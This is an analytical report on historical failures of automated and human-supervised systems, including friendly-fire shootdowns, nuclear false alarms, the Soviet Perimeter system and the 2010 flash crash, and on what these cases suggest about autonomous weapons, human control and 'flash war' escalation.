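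Scharre reports that a person approved this launch, which fits the British account. If he is right, the human in the loop approved the computer's mistake. Hawley, however, blames the army's reliance on automatic mode for both Patriot shootdowns. Scharre also reports that a day after this launch, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the battery and destroyed the radar without killing anyone.

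Commanders then put the launchers on standby so that somebody could check the target again before a battery fired, but the software stayed in automatic mode. On 2 April radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and the officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but in automatic mode a ready launcher would fire at any threat on the screen, and one did. The interceptor found no ballistic missile where it was sent and probably locked onto the nearest object, a US Navy F/A-18. Its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died. UPI (2003) reported that in his last email home he had listed American Patriots among his main worries.

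Investigators also disagreed about blame. According to Hawley, an army board wanted to reprimand the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crew had done what the army trained them to do. A Central Command spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted, according to *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004). American investigators found no negligence in the Tornado case either, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

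The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the whole campaign. Patriot fired at all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none caused damage or deaths. During the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles, so even a tiny error rate could be deadly. The board found that the encrypted identification system had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and that links between batteries, warning aircraft and ships were weak. It recommended giving operators more control.

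### What a supervisor needs

The Vincennes and Tornado shootdowns call for different remedies. The Vincennes crew had access to an accurate altitude, so a clearer display or a glance at a console could have corrected their mistake. The Patriot crew's screen showed the wrong symbol. The computer would probably have corrected it if they had waited, but waiting is dangerous if a missile really is coming. To reject the symbol within a minute, the crew needed information from another source, such as a working data link to headquarters.

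Suppose a computer mistakes a friendly aircraft for an enemy with probability q, and a human supervisor catches a share c of those mistakes. The chance of a wrongful shot is then q(1 − c). A supervisor who sees only the computer's label has little basis for disagreeing with it, so c is close to zero and supervision prevents almost none of the wrongful shots.

Time helps only if the supervisor can use it to learn something. Rogers gained about a minute and a half by waiting while the airliner closed from 20 miles to 10, but the most important information he received in that time was false. His crew had enough people to check one another, and one officer had suggested that the aircraft might be an airliner, but nobody followed it up.

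It is hard to give crews practice because emergencies are rare. After the Patriot shootdowns, an American general asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that anyone can, arguing that people are poor at watching a system that nearly always works. He also argues that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is, in practice, fully automatic. The army had trained operators largely through set drills, which taught them to carry out a launch but not to question one.

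The army has since taught Patriot crews to question the computer's classifications and added checks to the firing process. But Hawley reported in 2017 that crews still made similar mistakes when tests of new software departed from the script. Though his account is partly a personal story of ignored warnings, the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions about training.

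More recent equipment has not removed the problem. In December 2024 the USS Gettysburg, another Aegis cruiser, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second. Its crew had mistaken the returning jets for anti-ship cruise missiles, according to Task & Purpose. Both aviators in the first jet survived. The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* reports that investigators blamed too little training with the rest of the carrier group and a lack of "forceful backup", which means speaking up firmly when a colleague makes a mistake. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) also cites failed equipment and a long pattern of rushed training. The navy has a code word, "Bittersweet", to warn of possible friendly fire, but commanders saw the danger too late to use it.

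Scharre makes the best case for supervision, arguing that people stopped the Patriot errors from becoming a long series of shootdowns, which a fully autonomous system might have continued until it ran out of missiles. This is plausible, but most of the credit belongs to senior officers, who had days to think. After the second shootdown, they barred the batteries from firing without Air Force permission, and Patriot launched no more missiles in that campaign. The crews at the consoles had only seconds or minutes and did not prevent either loss.

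An officer who reviews a strike planned with software such as Maven may have hours, so time pressure is less of a problem than it was for a Patriot crew. The review is still weak if everything the officer sees comes from the same data that caused the software's error.

### Flight PS752

Human control alone does not prevent such errors. On 8 January 2020, a crew from Iran's Revolutionary Guards fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 as it climbed away from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Hours earlier, Iran had retaliated for the killing of Qassem Soleimani, and the crew expected an American response.

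Iran's aviation investigators reported that the crew had moved their missile vehicle without properly realigning its radar. This put its bearings off by more than 100 degrees, so an airliner leaving Tehran appeared to be approaching the city. The operator could not reach his commanders and fired without the required approval. Canada and Ukraine have called Iran's explanation incomplete, but nobody has shown that the weapon fired by itself. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defences, examines this case alongside Flight 655 and Patriot.

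The operator had much the same problems as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado: false information about the target, a broken link to headquarters and very little time. An automatic system using the same misaligned radar could have fired too. A rule that stopped launches whenever the link to headquarters failed might have saved the airliner, but it would also have let an enemy disable the battery by jamming its radio.

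### The case for fast defences

People can also die because a crew hesitates, as happened on the Stark. Crowe defended sending an Aegis cruiser to the Gulf because Iran had Silkworm anti-ship missiles, which could arrive within seconds of launch. Despite his criticism, Hawley accepts that only a highly automated defence can cope with many ballistic missiles at once, and that operators who interfere too much could let some through.

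Armed forces still need defences against ballistic missiles. On 5 June 2026 Iran fired seven towards Kuwait and Bahrain, and CENTCOM (2026) said American forces had intercepted six of them. The restrictions that followed White's death in 2003 would be judged very differently if Iraq had fired more missiles while Patriot crews were waiting for permission to fire.

The argument is strongest for targets that could plausibly only be missiles. A ballistic missile falls much faster and more steeply than any airliner. An anti-radiation missile can resemble a descending jet, and the broader a computer's criteria for identifying one, the more jets will match them. Armies can therefore allow automatic fire at ballistic missiles while requiring a separate check for anything that flies like an aircraft. This policy would not have saved White, because the computer never classified his aircraft. He died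 because of a false track and a safety measure that the officer in charge did not fully understand.

### Why no wider war followed

The two Patriot shootdowns are weak evidence about escalation because the victims were on the same side as the people who fired. Britain had no reason to retaliate, and its investigators exchanged evidence freely with the Americans.

Flight 655 is a much harder test because an American warship killed 290 civilians during a battle with Iran. President Ronald Reagan expressed regret the same day but called the shooting a "proper defensive action" (Reagan Library, 1988). In August the Pentagon admitted the error but cleared the captain and crew (Los Angeles Times, *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*). In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without accepting legal liability.

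Iran's leaders said the attack was deliberate, so these steps do not explain their restraint. Iran was losing ground to Iraq after eight years of war, and the US Navy had sunk or crippled several of its ships that April, so it may have been too weak to escalate openly. About two weeks after the shootdown, Iran accepted a United Nations ceasefire. Some historians think the loss of the airliner helped persuade its leaders that the United States was entering the war against them. Some investigators suspected Iran of ordering the Lockerbie airliner bombing that December in revenge, though a court later convicted a Libyan intelligence officer.

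Iran itself shot down Flight PS752, and most of the dead were Iranian or of Iranian descent. It denied responsibility for three days and then admitted the mistake, which led to protests in Iran. Neither Ukraine nor Canada was going to attack Iran over it, and Washington and Tehran were already de-escalating.

Weakness doesn't fully explain this restraint, because stronger states have also held back. In 1983 a Soviet fighter pilot shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing 269 people, including an American congressman. The United States condemned the attack but did not retaliate with force. Leaders in all these cases had days to work out what had happened and decide how to respond. They would have had far less time if automated weapons on the other side had been set to return fire.

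## False nuclear warnings and the Soviet Perimeter system

A long-range missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast takes less. Since the late 1970s, American nuclear plans have included launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's warheads land. The National Security Archive (2019), a non-governmental group that publishes declassified documents, reports that critics have often objected to this policy because it risks an accidental launch.

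Between 1979 and 1983, American and Soviet warning systems reported attacks that were not happening, and neither side fired. The American officers could check the reports against a second source of evidence, while the Soviet officer had to rely much more on his own judgement.

### The test data of November 1979

NORAD, a joint US-Canadian command, watches for missile attacks on North America. Its satellites detect the heat of rocket motors and its radars track objects in flight, so a natural event that causes a false alarm in one system will probably not cause one in the other. In 1979 NORAD's computers in Colorado combined this information and sent it to the Pentagon, to a backup centre in Maryland and to Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles.

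Shortly before 9 a.m. on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet attack, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. The National Security Archive puts the number of missiles at 1,400. According to the U.S. Space Force, NORAD had scheduled a software test that simulated a third world war on an offline backup system, and the simulated data had entered the live system. Ten fighters took off, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and the president's airborne command post left without the president.

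The officers on duty contacted the radar stations, which had detected no missiles. The satellites did not confirm an attack either. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that some of the officers were sceptical from the start because relations with Moscow were fairly calm.

Sources conflict on how long NORAD took to rule out an attack. Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says the test data ran for three minutes and NORAD ruled out an attack after eight. A National Security Archive headline says that after eight minutes NORAD concluded an attack was under way. The foundation's version fits the radar reports better. But even eight minutes is longer than the three to seven minutes that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, thought a president would have in which to order retaliation.

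According to many accounts, a technician caused the fault by loading the wrong tape. NORAD's commander, General Hartinger (1980), told the head of the Air Force that months of tests had failed to reproduce the fault, and that a person, a computer or both might have caused it.

### The faulty chip of June 1980

NORAD tested its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending a message in the format of a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In 1980 a 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

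At about 2.26 a.m. on 3 June, Strategic Air Command's screen showed two missiles coming from submarines, and eighteen seconds later it showed 200. The duty officer ordered bomber crews to start their engines. The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to Carter, describes what followed. Strategic Air Command's screen then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. The Pentagon's showed 200 missiles and then 220, all of which had supposedly landed already. NORAD's screens stayed clear because they received their data by another route, so nobody there could see what the computer was sending.

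This was probably the night that Brzezinski's military assistant woke him at 3 a.m. to report a Soviet attack, then called again to say that 2,200 missiles were on their way. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when he learned in a third call that it was a false alarm. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) followed an official's memoir in dating the calls to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates them to June 1980. June 1980 is more plausible, because the November alarm came later in the morning.

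Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), who investigated the June alarms, report in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that officers rejected the data within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the command posts were seeing different things. Only the lack of sensor detections would have helped officers recognize the false alarm in November 1979, because programmers had designed the simulation to look like a real attack and the same computer fed it to several command posts at once.

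The alert still lasted 33 minutes. The Pentagon's duty officer called a conference of the command posts and then raised it to a higher level, which led Pacific Command's airborne command post to take off. He ended the conference after NORAD's commander confirmed that there was no threat. The senators said the higher-level conference was meant to make sure everyone knew the alarm was false. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) calls this explanation "way too generous" and argues that officers kept following their checklists after the evidence had shown the alarm was false. On 6 June NORAD deliberately reproduced the fault by running the same equipment. Strategic Air Command started its bombers' engines again, although NORAD had been looking for this error.

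Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had "in no way" come close to nuclear war. But *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, says the false warnings "nearly caused an international crisis". Both can be true because the senators were considering the chance of a launch, and a crisis can begin well before that. No bomber left the ground, and starting engines is easy to reverse, but an opponent may notice such precautions and take its own. After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". When reporters asked in 1980 whether Soviet officers might set off a chain reaction by responding to an American alert, a defence official could only say he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

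### What Petrov decided

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker near Moscow where staff checked warnings from new Soviet satellites. The computer reported a missile launch from the United States and then four more. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) suggests that high clouds over a missile base in Montana reflected sunlight into a satellite's heat sensors.

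Petrov reported a false alarm. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he distrusted the new satellites. Physics Today notes that ground radars showed nothing unusual. But the radars gave at most about 15 minutes' warning, compared with 30 for the satellites, so at first they would have shown nothing even in a real attack. Petrov had to judge the alarm before the radars could confirm it or rule it out.

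Petrov could not have started a nuclear war by confirming the alarm, because he had no authority to launch anything, although popular accounts say that he alone prevented one. Podvig (2025) explains in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that the General Staff would next have had to validate the alarm and arrange a call between the Soviet leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. They could then have issued a "preliminary command", which connected the equipment for sending launch orders, but they would normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before ordering a launch.

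*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* is less reassuring because it says Soviet leaders could also have launched on warning, though only after radars confirmed the satellite warning. By either account, the normal procedure did not allow a launch based on Petrov's satellites alone.

His decision still mattered. Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that the alarm could have led to a preliminary command. Soviet leaders already feared that Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise planned for that autumn, was cover for an attack. If they had also put their forces on high alert, the United States might have seen this as preparation for a first strike and raised its own alert level.

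### Why an alarm is hardest to dismiss in a crisis

How much to trust an alarm depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded. Let p be the chance of an attack on a given day, d the chance that the system detects a real attack, and f the chance of a false alarm on a day without an attack. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an alarm means an attack is dp / (dp + f(1 − p)).

Suppose the system detects 99 per cent of attacks and has a one in 1,000 chance of a false alarm each day. If the daily chance of an attack is one in a million, a million days would produce roughly one real alarm and 1,000 false ones. If the daily chance is one in 100, the same period would produce 9,900 real alarms and 990 false ones. The last column of the table covers cases where a separate, equally reliable sensor detects nothing.

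| Chance of attack before the alarm | Chance after the alarm | Chance if a separate sensor sees nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 9% |

The equipment is the same in every row of the table. A government that already fears an attack has good reason to believe an alarm, even a false one, so an error that officers would dismiss in a quiet week could convince them in a crisis. In the invented examples at the start of this report, striking first became attractive when leaders put the chance of an enemy attack above 50 per cent, or above 20 per cent with more effective weapons. An alarm in a crisis raises the estimate above both thresholds, and a second sensor that detects nothing lowers it below both again.

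This works only if the two sensors fail independently. Another screen fed by NORAD's computer would have added almost nothing.

The real system gave false alarms more often than the example assumes. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences held from January 1979 to June 1980 about possible threats to North America. Four alarms reached the more senior level, about one every four and a half months. One came in October 1979, when a radar misidentified a falling rocket body as a submarine's missile. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) reports that Brzezinski's assistant wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

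At that rate, the 91 per cent in the table falls to about 58 per cent, because people have less reason to believe a system that is often wrong. Brown worried that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a real one, and the senators asked whether officers could handle a real attack that began with false data.

The false-alarm rate may also rise in a crisis, as both sides move forces and test missiles, but the example holds it fixed. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four missiles from submarines in a training exercise, and one at first seemed to be heading for the United States. The faulty chip caused its false alarm less than three months later. Scott Sagan, who studied American nuclear accidents, argues that officers might have reacted more strongly if the false alarm had coincided with a Soviet test or a political crisis.

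### Perimeter

Soviet planners also feared an attack that would kill their leaders before they could order retaliation. Perimeter, which the Soviet Union built in 1984 according to KPBS (2009), was a backup for that situation. Its rockets carried transmitters that would broadcast launch orders to missiles on the ground during a flight of 20 to 50 minutes. Missiles in silos could then fire without any action by their crews.

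*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* lists three conditions for launching without a direct order from the leader:

- The leader had given permission in advance, probably along with the preliminary command.
- The command system had lost contact with the leader.
- Sensors had detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, for example from shaking of the ground.

Officers at a surviving command post could then send the launch order. Perimeter's nickname, the "dead hand", comes from the original, more automatic plan. Once someone activated the system, it would launch the rockets unless ordered to stop within a set time. Soviet officials rejected this plan because they might have been unable to stop the launch. Podvig also cites Soviet documents showing that the command system never operated automatically. However, he says outsiders don't know how much freedom the officers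 at the reserve post had. The officers were in the loop, but with no word from their superiors and every condition met, they would have had little basis for refusing to launch.

The argument for Perimeter is that it could make nuclear war less likely. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes a Wired article in which two Russians familiar with the system, Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, said it was meant to stop Soviet leaders from launching too early. A leader facing an uncertain alarm could activate Perimeter and wait, because nothing would happen if the alarm was false and retaliation was assured if it was real.

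The earlier formula for crisis stability supports this. If assured retaliation makes being struck first seem less disastrous, with a value of, say, −80 instead of −100, the threshold for striking first rises from 50 to about 63 per cent.

This argument holds even if the enemy does not know about Perimeter, which matters because Moscow did not explain its launch procedures to Washington. But it is unclear how much pressure there was to relieve, since Soviet forces already planned to absorb an attack before retaliating. Podvig cites a document based on the assumption that only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

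Perimeter's conditions also relied on better evidence than a satellite warning, since neither sunlight on clouds nor a faulty chip can cause a nuclear explosion. An accidental explosion during a crisis, combined with a communications failure, would have been more dangerous. Soviet leaders might have decided not to retaliate for a single explosion, but officers cut off from them could not have known of that decision.

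Perimeter may still be in use. Viktor Yesin, a former senior officer in Russia's missile forces, said in an interview quoted by Warrior Maven that it was working and that Russia had improved it, but did not explain how. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has allowed it to use nuclear weapons if it has reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way. Podvig thinks this provision may be meant partly to keep attackers uncertain.

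### How far the comparison with autonomous weapons goes

NORAD's computers reported attacks and people decided how to respond, so the computers were more like targeting software such as Maven than a weapon with humans out of the loop. The automatic version of Perimeter would have been closer to an autonomous weapon, although people had chosen its missiles' targets in advance.

A mistake by a conventional weapon might kill a few people rather than millions, but conventional weapons have many more chances to make one. If 500 drones each assess 20 objects a day and wrongly attack one in 10,000, they will make one wrong attack a day on average. The country attacked must then decide whether the attack was deliberate. Bayes' rule applies here too, so the more that country already expects a war, the less likely it is to believe the attack was an accident.

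Strategic Air Command could respond to a doubtful warning by starting its bombers' engines, which protected the bombers without committing it to an attack. A loitering munition that has found a possible target can only attack or keep searching, unless its designers let it refer the decision to an operator. A small drone with one camera also cannot check the target with a second kind of sensor.

The known false alarms are necessarily ones that people survived. Four serious alarms without a war are also too few to give a reliable estimate of the risk. Even if each had a 50 per cent chance of starting a war, all four would end peacefully about one time in 16.

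Optimists can reply that some alarms stopped well short of war. None of the 147 possible threats led to a missile attack conference, the level that brings in the president, though some should have if the system had often come close to war. This is reasonable evidence that the safeguards had some margin in fairly calm years. False warnings during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 also passed without a launch, but they are too few to show that the same margin exists in a crisis.

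### Pledges to keep humans in control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised some form of human control over nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's fact sheet *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026. It lists no pledge from Israel or North Korea.

The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep humans involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Trump administration renewed the American commitment in May 2026. Russia said that year that human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces, and India and Pakistan have made similar statements.

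The US-Chinese statement covers less than the 2022 promise. A president could meet its requirement by making the final decision, even if software had introduced an error while filtering the warning data. Researchers have tested language models in simulated nuclear decisions, but using AI to process information is a more immediate prospect. Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the commander of US nuclear forces, who said in March that AI was "now integral" to the command's data analysis. The nuclear powers have not agreed on what human control means, and the major ones are not holding talks on how to enforce it.

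In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that every nuclear power would keep such a promise. They cite Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand", as a precedent and think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Perimeter is also a precedent for restraint, because Soviet leaders considered automatic launch but did not adopt it. However, outsiders could not confirm that at the time, and a pledge about software would be just as hard to check today.

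The pledges would not have prevented the alarms of 1979, 1980 or 1983, when people were already in control. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* discusses what would have happened if an AI system's assessment had replaced the strange numbers on the screen. Calling NORAD might not have settled the matter if nobody there understood how the software had reached its conclusion. After June 1980, Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's reports with data straight from the sensors. None of the pledges on the Arms Control Association's list includes an equivalent check for AI.

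## The 2010 stock market crash and the idea of a "flash war"

The officers who dismissed the nuclear alarms of 1979 and 1980 had several minutes to call radar stations and compare screens, but automated systems can react to one another in fractions of a second. The best-documented case occurred on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered in about 36 minutes. Traders were already nervous about Greece's debts, but no news explained the speed of the fall and rebound. Writers on autonomous weapons have since used this "flash crash" as a model for a "flash war", in which automated forces would escalate a conflict before people could intervene.

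### How the market fell and recovered

Two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated the crash together. Their September 2010 findings, listed in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, begin with one large sale. At 2.32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The value of an E-mini follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, so investors who own shares can sell E-minis to protect themselves against falling prices. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that the press widely identified the seller as Waddell & Reed. The firm said that many others had traded the contract that day and that it had not meant to disrupt the market.

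The seller used a program that was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. As a result, Scharre notes, a sale that would normally have taken several hours took about 20 minutes. The rule made sense only if heavy trading meant that there were plenty of buyers.

Many of the first contracts went to high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long. These firms soon began reselling the contracts, often to one another. In 14 seconds near the bottom of the crash, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The regulators compared this to a game of hot potato. The reselling raised trading volume, so the seller's program could sell faster even though few new buyers had arrived.

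By 2.45 p.m. the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Fewer than 1,050 buy orders remained, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. Duffy (2010), chairman of the exchange's owner, told the Senate that sales of 1,100 contracts then pushed the price down 12.75 points in about half a second. This set off an automatic safeguard that stopped trades for five seconds, though traders could still place, change or cancel orders. An auction then set a new price, and the market steadied. The E-mini had fallen 5.1 per cent in 13 minutes, and it rose 6.4 per cent over the next 23.

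The stock exchanges had no equivalent safeguard, and CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, testified that shares kept falling while the E-mini recovered. CME had an interest in praising its own software, but the regulators also found that the damage continued elsewhere. Between 2.40 and 3 p.m., investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2.40 levels. The exchanges later cancelled those trades.

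### Why the causes are still in dispute

Many traders doubted the official explanation, according to Euromoney's *Securities trading*. The regulators' Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee acknowledged that observers disagreed about how much each cause mattered.

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), is the most detailed study and draws on records of every account that traded the E-mini. In a 2014 revision, they concluded that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not cause it. These traders' computers tended to take the last contracts available at a given price just before the price moved, which left slower traders with a worse price. The regulators had used an early version of this research, so their findings and the study's do not independently confirm each other.

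In the later journal version, Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fast traders had followed much the same pattern during the crash as on the three previous days. Together with slower short-term dealers, they never held more than a net 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. The market ran short of buyers, so prices could collapse without any trading program malfunctioning.

Other researchers found warning signs in the hours of trading before the crash. The data company Nanex argued that the fund's program never placed orders to sell immediately at the best available price, but a later study found that about half the program's orders were of this kind.

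In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating the market. A CFTC official said his conduct was "at least significantly responsible" for the imbalance between buyers and sellers. Sarao later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing orders he intended to cancel, but his plea does not establish how much of the crash he caused.

Experts with complete trading records still disagreed years later about what caused the crash, so a government would struggle to work out in minutes why two sets of automated weapons had started fighting. At best, it would have only its own side's data, which it might suspect the enemy of altering.

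### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In July 2012 Knight Capital, a firm that handled about a tenth of trading in American shares, updated the software that sent its orders to exchanges. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician copied the new code to only seven of eight servers. The eighth server still contained a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched it on. Knight had also moved the counter that was supposed to stop the old function, without testing the function again.

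On 1 August, customer orders with that setting reached the eighth server, which kept trading after it had filled them. It made about 4 million trades in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 orders, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the old function, but Knight had not designed these as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Senior staff then saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, which no software enforced. While looking for the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers began to malfunction too.

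Knight's loss shows what can happen when people supervise a fast system without understanding its fault, rather than when rival programs provoke one another. Other firms' programs traded with Knight's, and some got better prices as a result, but no general crash followed. The nearest military parallel is Scharre's example of a drone that keeps attacking wrong targets until someone regains control. A limit on the number of attacks, enforced by a device separate from the targeting software, would help with such a fault even if nobody understood it.

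### Scharre's step from markets to war

Scharre uses the flash crash to explain why automated systems might be especially dangerous when they compete. Trading firms keep their programs secret because a rival who can predict a program can exploit it, and armies have even stronger reasons for secrecy. Each army can test its weapons against its guess about the enemy's software, but neither can test how the two real systems will interact. Making a weapon less predictable protects it from exploitation but also makes this interaction harder to foresee.

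Competition also makes it risky to slow down. Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre, cites a question from Robert Work, the former Pentagon official who started Project Maven: what should the United States do if its rivals' machines make worse decisions but make them faster? An army that waits for human approval might lose before its better judgement can help.

After the 2010 crash, American regulators introduced pauses in trading for individual shares whose prices moved too quickly. Scharre reports that a handful of these took effect on a normal day, but more than 1,000 did on one day in August 2015. The futures exchange still uses automatic pauses, and Interactive Brokers records several on 9 April 2025, after an announcement about American tariffs. Battlefields have no such safeguard, as Scharre wrote in Foreign Policy (2018), because no authority has the power to halt both armies.

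The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* extends the argument to weapons that require human approval. A commander with minutes to respond to an apparent invasion may accept whatever the software recommends, so human approval would delay escalation without preventing it. The article suggests a treaty that builds pauses into military AI. Rivals would have to agree on the pauses in advance, though, and an aggressor might learn to stay just below the level of violence that triggers one.

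Three American officers, Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), wrote an imaginary history in which a flash war leads to a limited nuclear exchange between the United States and China on 17 May 2024. Neither side has deployed fully autonomous weapons, and leaders on both sides authorise the nuclear attacks. The scenario therefore depends on people making decisions in a crisis they no longer understand, rather than on machines taking over the war.

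### A toy model of automated retaliation

Whether an exchange of fire grows or dies out depends on how many replies each attack provokes. The model below illustrates this with invented numbers. Both sides have set their weapons to retaliate automatically, and one side makes a single attack, perhaps by mistake. Each attack draws an average of k replies from the other side two seconds later, so round n has kⁿ replies on average.

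Thirty seconds contain 15 rounds. If k is 1.5, the fifteenth round has about 438 replies. If k is 0.8, it has an average of 0.04 replies, so the exchange has almost certainly ended. The table also shows the effects of a pause after the third round and of a limited stock of weapons. Its totals include the first attack, and its round numbers exclude time spent in a pause.

| What happens | Replies in round 15 | Total attacks by then |
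|---|---|---|
| k = 1.5, with no limit | 438 | 1,312 |
| k = 0.8, with no limit | 0.04 | 5 |
| k = 1.5, but people end the exchange after round 3 | 0 | 8 |
| k = 1.5, with a pause after round 3 and no change of settings | 438 | 1,312 |
| k = 1.5, with a pause after round 3 and k = 0.8 afterwards | 0.2 | 21 |
| k = 1.5, with 100 weapons on each side | 0 | 200 |

A pause only postpones the attacks unless someone uses it to change the weapons' orders. The five-second pause in 2010 gave traders time to place new buy orders. In the model, the third round ends after six seconds, so software would have to start the pause, and leaders might need it to last for hours. A limited supply of weapons would limit the damage, but both sides would use all 200 within 22 seconds, probably before anyone had understood the first report.

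The two sides can have different settings. If one side averages 1.5 replies to each attack and the other 0.6, the number of attacks falls by 10% every two rounds (1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9), and the exchange dies out. One government can therefore stop the spiral by restraining its own weapons, without a referee or a treaty. It would have to accept launching fewer attacks than it suffered, which is hard to promise in a war.

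Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist who studied the causes of war, found a similar condition in his model of arms races. If x and y are two countries' military spending, his equations can be written as:

dx/dt = ay − mx + g

dy/dt = bx − ny + h

Here a and b measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's spending, m and n measure how strongly the cost of its own arms holds it back, and g and h measure its standing grievances. Spending levels off if ab is less than mn. If ab is greater than mn and the grievances are positive, spending grows without limit. In the toy model, the product of the two sides' reply rates corresponds to ab, and the threshold is 1.

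Richardson was describing budgets that change over years, so taxpayers have time to object. He said his equations showed "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Automated retaliation could make that assumption more realistic, because nobody would have time to think during the first few rounds.

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, describe a fictional war that resembles the case where k is above 1. Governments program "red lines" into fleets of drones, which counterattack too strongly whenever a rival crosses one. Each counterattack crosses another red line, and leaders struggle to reverse the process without looking weak. The story illustrates how k could become too high, but it does not establish that any government would choose such settings.

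### Where the analogy breaks down

The model's two-second rounds are unrealistic for most weapons, which take longer than that to reach their targets. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour needs six minutes to cover 10 kilometres. With rounds of that length, the first three would take 18 minutes and all fifteen an hour and a half. Leaders might still be confused, but they could order their forces to stop launching. Rounds of a few seconds are plausible for cyberattacks, for jamming, and for weapons already very close together, such as two drone swarms facing each other across a front line.

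Even a fast exchange limited to computer networks could cause the inadvertent escalation Posen described, for example by disabling part of a missile-warning system, although people would still decide what to do next.

Many automated weapons are also unlikely to start a chain of attacks. When a Phalanx gun destroys an incoming missile, it hits nothing that would trigger another automatic attack. A chain requires weapons that strike back at launchers, radars or bases. Radar-hunting munitions such as the Harpy come closer to this, because an air-defence battery has to switch on its radar to detect them, and they can then home in on its signal.

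The disappearance of buyers was central to the flash crash. Trading firms made the crash worse by switching off their programs, which removed buyers when the market needed them. War has no clear equivalent, because weapons that stop firing usually slow the fighting. In this respect a battle should be easier to calm than a market, although an army that stops first may suffer for it.

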